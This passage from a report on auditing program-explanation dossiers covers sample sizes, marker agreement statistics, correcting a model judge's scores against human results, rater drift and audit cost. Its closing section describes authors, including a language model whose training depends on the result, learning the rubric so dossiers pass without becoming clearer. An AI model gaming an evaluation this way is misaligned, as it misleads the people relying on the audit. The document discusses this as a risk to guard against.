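Detecting a change between rounds takes more. Suppose the true pass rate falls from p₁ to p₂, and the organisers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. Each round then needs about

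n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 70%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 dossiers per round. With 176 per round, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 59%. These figures assume that the dossiers are a sample of the authors' work, which is appropriate if the organisers want to know whether that work is getting worse. If they care only about the dossiers on two fixed lists of 1,664 each, about 250 per round are enough.

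Serious faults, such as a dossier that would lead a maintainer to break a working program, may be so rare that the sample contains none. If 1% of dossiers had one, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. In general, finding none in n dossiers puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

which is 1% for n = 300. This assumes that readers notice every serious fault. If they catch only a share s, the limit becomes 3 / (n × s), or 1.25% when s is 0.8. The planted faults give an estimate of s, though a rough one. If readers catch 16 of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

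The 7-point margin allows for chance in which dossiers the organisers draw, but not in which readers they recruit. Suppose 11 readers take 16 dossiers each. Some readers are better at this than others, so each reader's results are slightly correlated, perhaps at 0.05. That multiplies the variance by 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.75 and widens the margin to more than 9 points. Recruiting more readers and giving each fewer dossiers reduces the problem. Kang and colleagues faced the same issue with 23 scrambled versions of each expression, so they treated each expression and all its versions as a single unit when calculating their margins.

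### How far do the markers agree?

The organisers should measure agreement between markers and expect it to be high, because when two markers disagree about the same answer, at least one has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear. Readers can get different results on the same dossier without either being at fault, since one may have understood it and the other not.

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, A_o. Two markers who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they mark carelessly, so many statistics subtract an expected level of agreement, A_e. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives their common form:

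(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

In Cohen's kappa, A_e is the agreement we would expect if each marker kept their own pass rate but gave out passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every answer passes. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), two researchers checked whether the facts supported 59 explanations of why a shopper might like a product, and they agreed on 58. Halimeh and colleagues considered kappa uninformative because almost every explanation passed, so they reported the raw agreement of 98.3%. The table gives kappa for two ways the researchers could have agreed on 58 of 59.

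| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared failure | 58 | 0 | 1 | 98.3% | 0 | 0.98 |
| One shared failure | 57 | 1 | 1 | 98.3% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

A single explanation moves kappa from 0 to 0.66. When the same researchers sorted 79 explanations into categories that were all well represented, they agreed on 97.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.97.

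The same thing happens in two other papers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0 where one rater gave every item the same label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 for raters who agreed on 13 of 14 items. It also reports 0 for a measure on which they agreed on all 14, which must be a mistake because kappa is then either 1 or undefined.

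Both papers also report Gwet's AC1, shown in the last column of the table. For pass-or-fail marks, AC1 sets the expected agreement A_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the markers' average pass rate, so A_e is small when nearly everything passes. AC1 can therefore overstate how far agreement exceeds chance. Two markers who each passed 95% of answers at random would get an AC1 of about 0.90 and a kappa of 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning that AC1 rests on a different model from kappa and can't simply replace it. In a similar case, where two sets of labels agreed 95.1% of the time but chance alone would have produced 93.0%, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) calls the kappa of 0.29 more honest than the raw agreement.

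The organisers should publish how many answers both markers passed, how many both failed and how many they disagreed on, because no single number solves this problem. The failure counts matter most because failures determine which dossiers go back for repair. Answers from the faulty and mismatched dossiers help because they give the markers more failures to agree or disagree about.

In Halimeh and colleagues' check, the small sample is a bigger limitation than the choice of statistic. A model judge had found unsupported claims in 0.8% of all the explanations. Even if people had found no fault in 59 explanations, the true rate could have been as high as 5%.

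### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can score all 1,664 dossiers cheaply, but its average may be wrong. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduce a method that uses a smaller set of human results to estimate this kind of error and subtract it. They note that for averages, the method is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey sampling.

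Suppose people have tested n random dossiers and M others have only the judge's score. Write f for the judge's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail) and Y for the human result. Then

estimate = (average of f over the M dossiers) − (average of f − Y over the n dossiers)

variance = σ²(f) / M + σ²(f − Y) / n

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the total. The judge's mistakes largely determine the margin, because M is much larger than n. For pass-or-fail verdicts, σ²(f − Y) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the judge's bias, which is equivalent to a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

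In this invented example, readers test 176 dossiers and pass 141 of them, or 80.1%. On their own, these results have a margin of error of 5.9 points. The table shows the effect of adding scores from either of two judges, who each rate the other 1,488 dossiers.

| | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passed, of 176 | 14 | 27 |
| Wrongly failed, of 176 | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement with readers | 90% | 80% |
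| Judge's pass rate on the other 1,488 | 86% | 90% |
| Corrected estimate | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Margin | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |

The careful judge narrows the margin as much as testing another 72 dossiers would. The careless judge agrees with readers on four dossiers out of five, but adding it makes the estimate worse than using the human results alone. PPI++, an improved version of the method, gives a poor judge less weight. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that, with large enough samples, the PPI++ margin is never wider than the margin from human results alone.

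Even the careful judge's result needs the correction. Its raw figure would be 86% with a margin of only 1.8 points, which would look precise but exclude the readers' 80%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

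Arawjo's rules of thumb are also that the correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between judge and people is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The two judges above score 0.43 and 0.05. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

The correction works only if the human results come from the random sample and nobody used them to tune the judge. Each round also needs its own human results, because the judge's bias can change. If a new language model writes dossiers in a style that the judge passes more often, the pass rate may rise while readers do no better. The human results should measure how well readers do the tasks. If Y were people's opinion of each dossier, the correction would only make the judge's average match those opinions, including any that were wrong.

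### Repeating the audit

Each round needs a new random sample and new tasks, since authors and readers may remember the old ones. But if the pass rate then falls from 80% to 70%, the cause may be worse dossiers, weaker readers or stricter markers. Examiners have the same problem when they compare tests from different years, and they link the tests through shared tasks and raters. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* explains that the link weakens if raters become stricter or more lenient (rater drift) or if a task becomes easier, for example because people have seen it before (item drift).

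In an audit, anchor items provide this link. These are dossiers of known quality that appear in every round. If the pass rate falls by ten points on the new dossiers and by eight on the anchors, most of the fall probably comes from the people taking part. Many-facet Rasch models make the adjustment more carefully. Adapted to an audit, the simplest version says that if P is the chance of success on a task, then

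ln(P / (1 − P)) = clarity of the dossier − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* also lets a rater's severity change over time. These models come from marking essays and performances, and nobody seems to have fitted one to tests of dossiers.

Anchor dossiers are expensive, and a small set reveals only large shifts. With 24 anchors and two readers for each, chance alone could change the pass rate by up to 16 percentage points from one round to the next. A reader who has already worked through an anchor also knows the answers, so the organisers should give anchors only to readers who haven't seen them and replace about a quarter of the anchors each round.

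Checking the markers takes much less work. The organisers can store 100 answers from earlier rounds and mix them in with the new ones to be marked again. The answers have not changed, so any change in the marks must come from the markers. Suppose they now fail 12 answers that passed before and pass three that failed. The pass rate has fallen by nine percentage points, and if the markers' standard had not changed, a shift at least this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

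*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* gives some reason to think that trained raters can stay consistent for years. It followed 315 practitioners who use the CAFAS scale to rate how well young people cope at school, at home and elsewhere. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with reference scores after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. For behaviour, the correlation fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after a year and then recovered to 0.945. Only 193 of the 315 had results after three years, and those who stayed may have been the better raters. Correlation also stays the same if a rater becomes uniformly stricter, so an audit should compare average marks as well.

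There is no evidence on how often to audit dossiers. Once or twice a year seems reasonable for a collection that changes slowly. More frequent rounds would reveal problems sooner, but each round would be smaller for the same total effort, and a round of 44 dossiers has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. More frequent rounds would also produce more false alarms. With four independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%.

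Some events should trigger an extra round without waiting for the next date:

- a different language model, template or search starts producing the dossiers or programs
- a user or reader finds a serious fault
- the model judge and the readers start to disagree more often
- many more dossiers than usual fail the automatic consistency checks.

### What happens to dossiers that fail?

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should withhold any prediction it can't explain well enough. They train a second program, the rejector, to score each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation and decides without them. In their main experiments, they counted an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, but they simulated the human judgments of plausibility. They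 also collected five human ratings for each of 1,050 explanations.

A similar rule could apply to dossiers. If a dossier fails, its owners withdraw it, and nobody edits the program or relies on an account of its mechanism until someone repairs the dossier. People can still run the program if a computer has verified it against a specification they trust, as with the sign function. The repaired dossier needs new readers and new tasks, and its original failure still counts in that round's pass rate.

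Stradiotti and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold by how many decisions people have time to make themselves. This is sensible for sharing out work, but it would be a bad way to set the pass mark for dossiers, because a busy team would lower its standards to shorten the queue.

Repairing only the dossiers that failed achieves little. If 35 of the 176 sampled dossiers fail, repairing them raises the pass rate for the full list by about two points and leaves around 300 untested dossiers that would probably fail too. The organisers should look for a shared cause, such as a field that the language model fills in badly, then correct it in every dossier and draw a new sample.

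### Cost, and authors who learn the rubric

A full round might contain 176 random dossiers, 40 suspicious ones, 40 faulty or mismatched ones and 24 anchors. If two readers each spend 40 minutes on every dossier, these 280 dossiers take about 373 hours. Testing the whole list in the same way would take about 2,200 hours. Using a second reader for only a quarter of the dossiers reduces the round to 233 hours but gives less information about how readers differ. Alternatively, with the careful judge from the earlier example, about 120 random dossiers give the same margin as 176 without it.

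Someone also has to write the 1,120 tasks. A script can produce many of them by running the program on new inputs, or by changing one instruction and recording what happens. Editing tasks are harder to automate because each needs a plausible new purpose for the program.

Authors will learn what scores well in the audit, especially if their pay or a model's training depends on the result. If readers are often asked what happens when an instruction is deleted, a dossier can pass by listing the effect of every deletion. Readers would look up the answers and might understand the mechanism no better. The organisers can publish the rubric, since hiding it would be unfair to honest authors, who need to know what a good dossier contains. They can keep the tasks secret, write them only after freezing the dossiers, and never give individual tasks to a language model that will revise the dossiers.

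Auditors can also include a few tasks of a kind that no previous round has used. If success on familiar kinds of task rises from 80% to 90% over several rounds while success on new kinds stays at 70%, the authors have probably learned the test without making their programs easier to understand.
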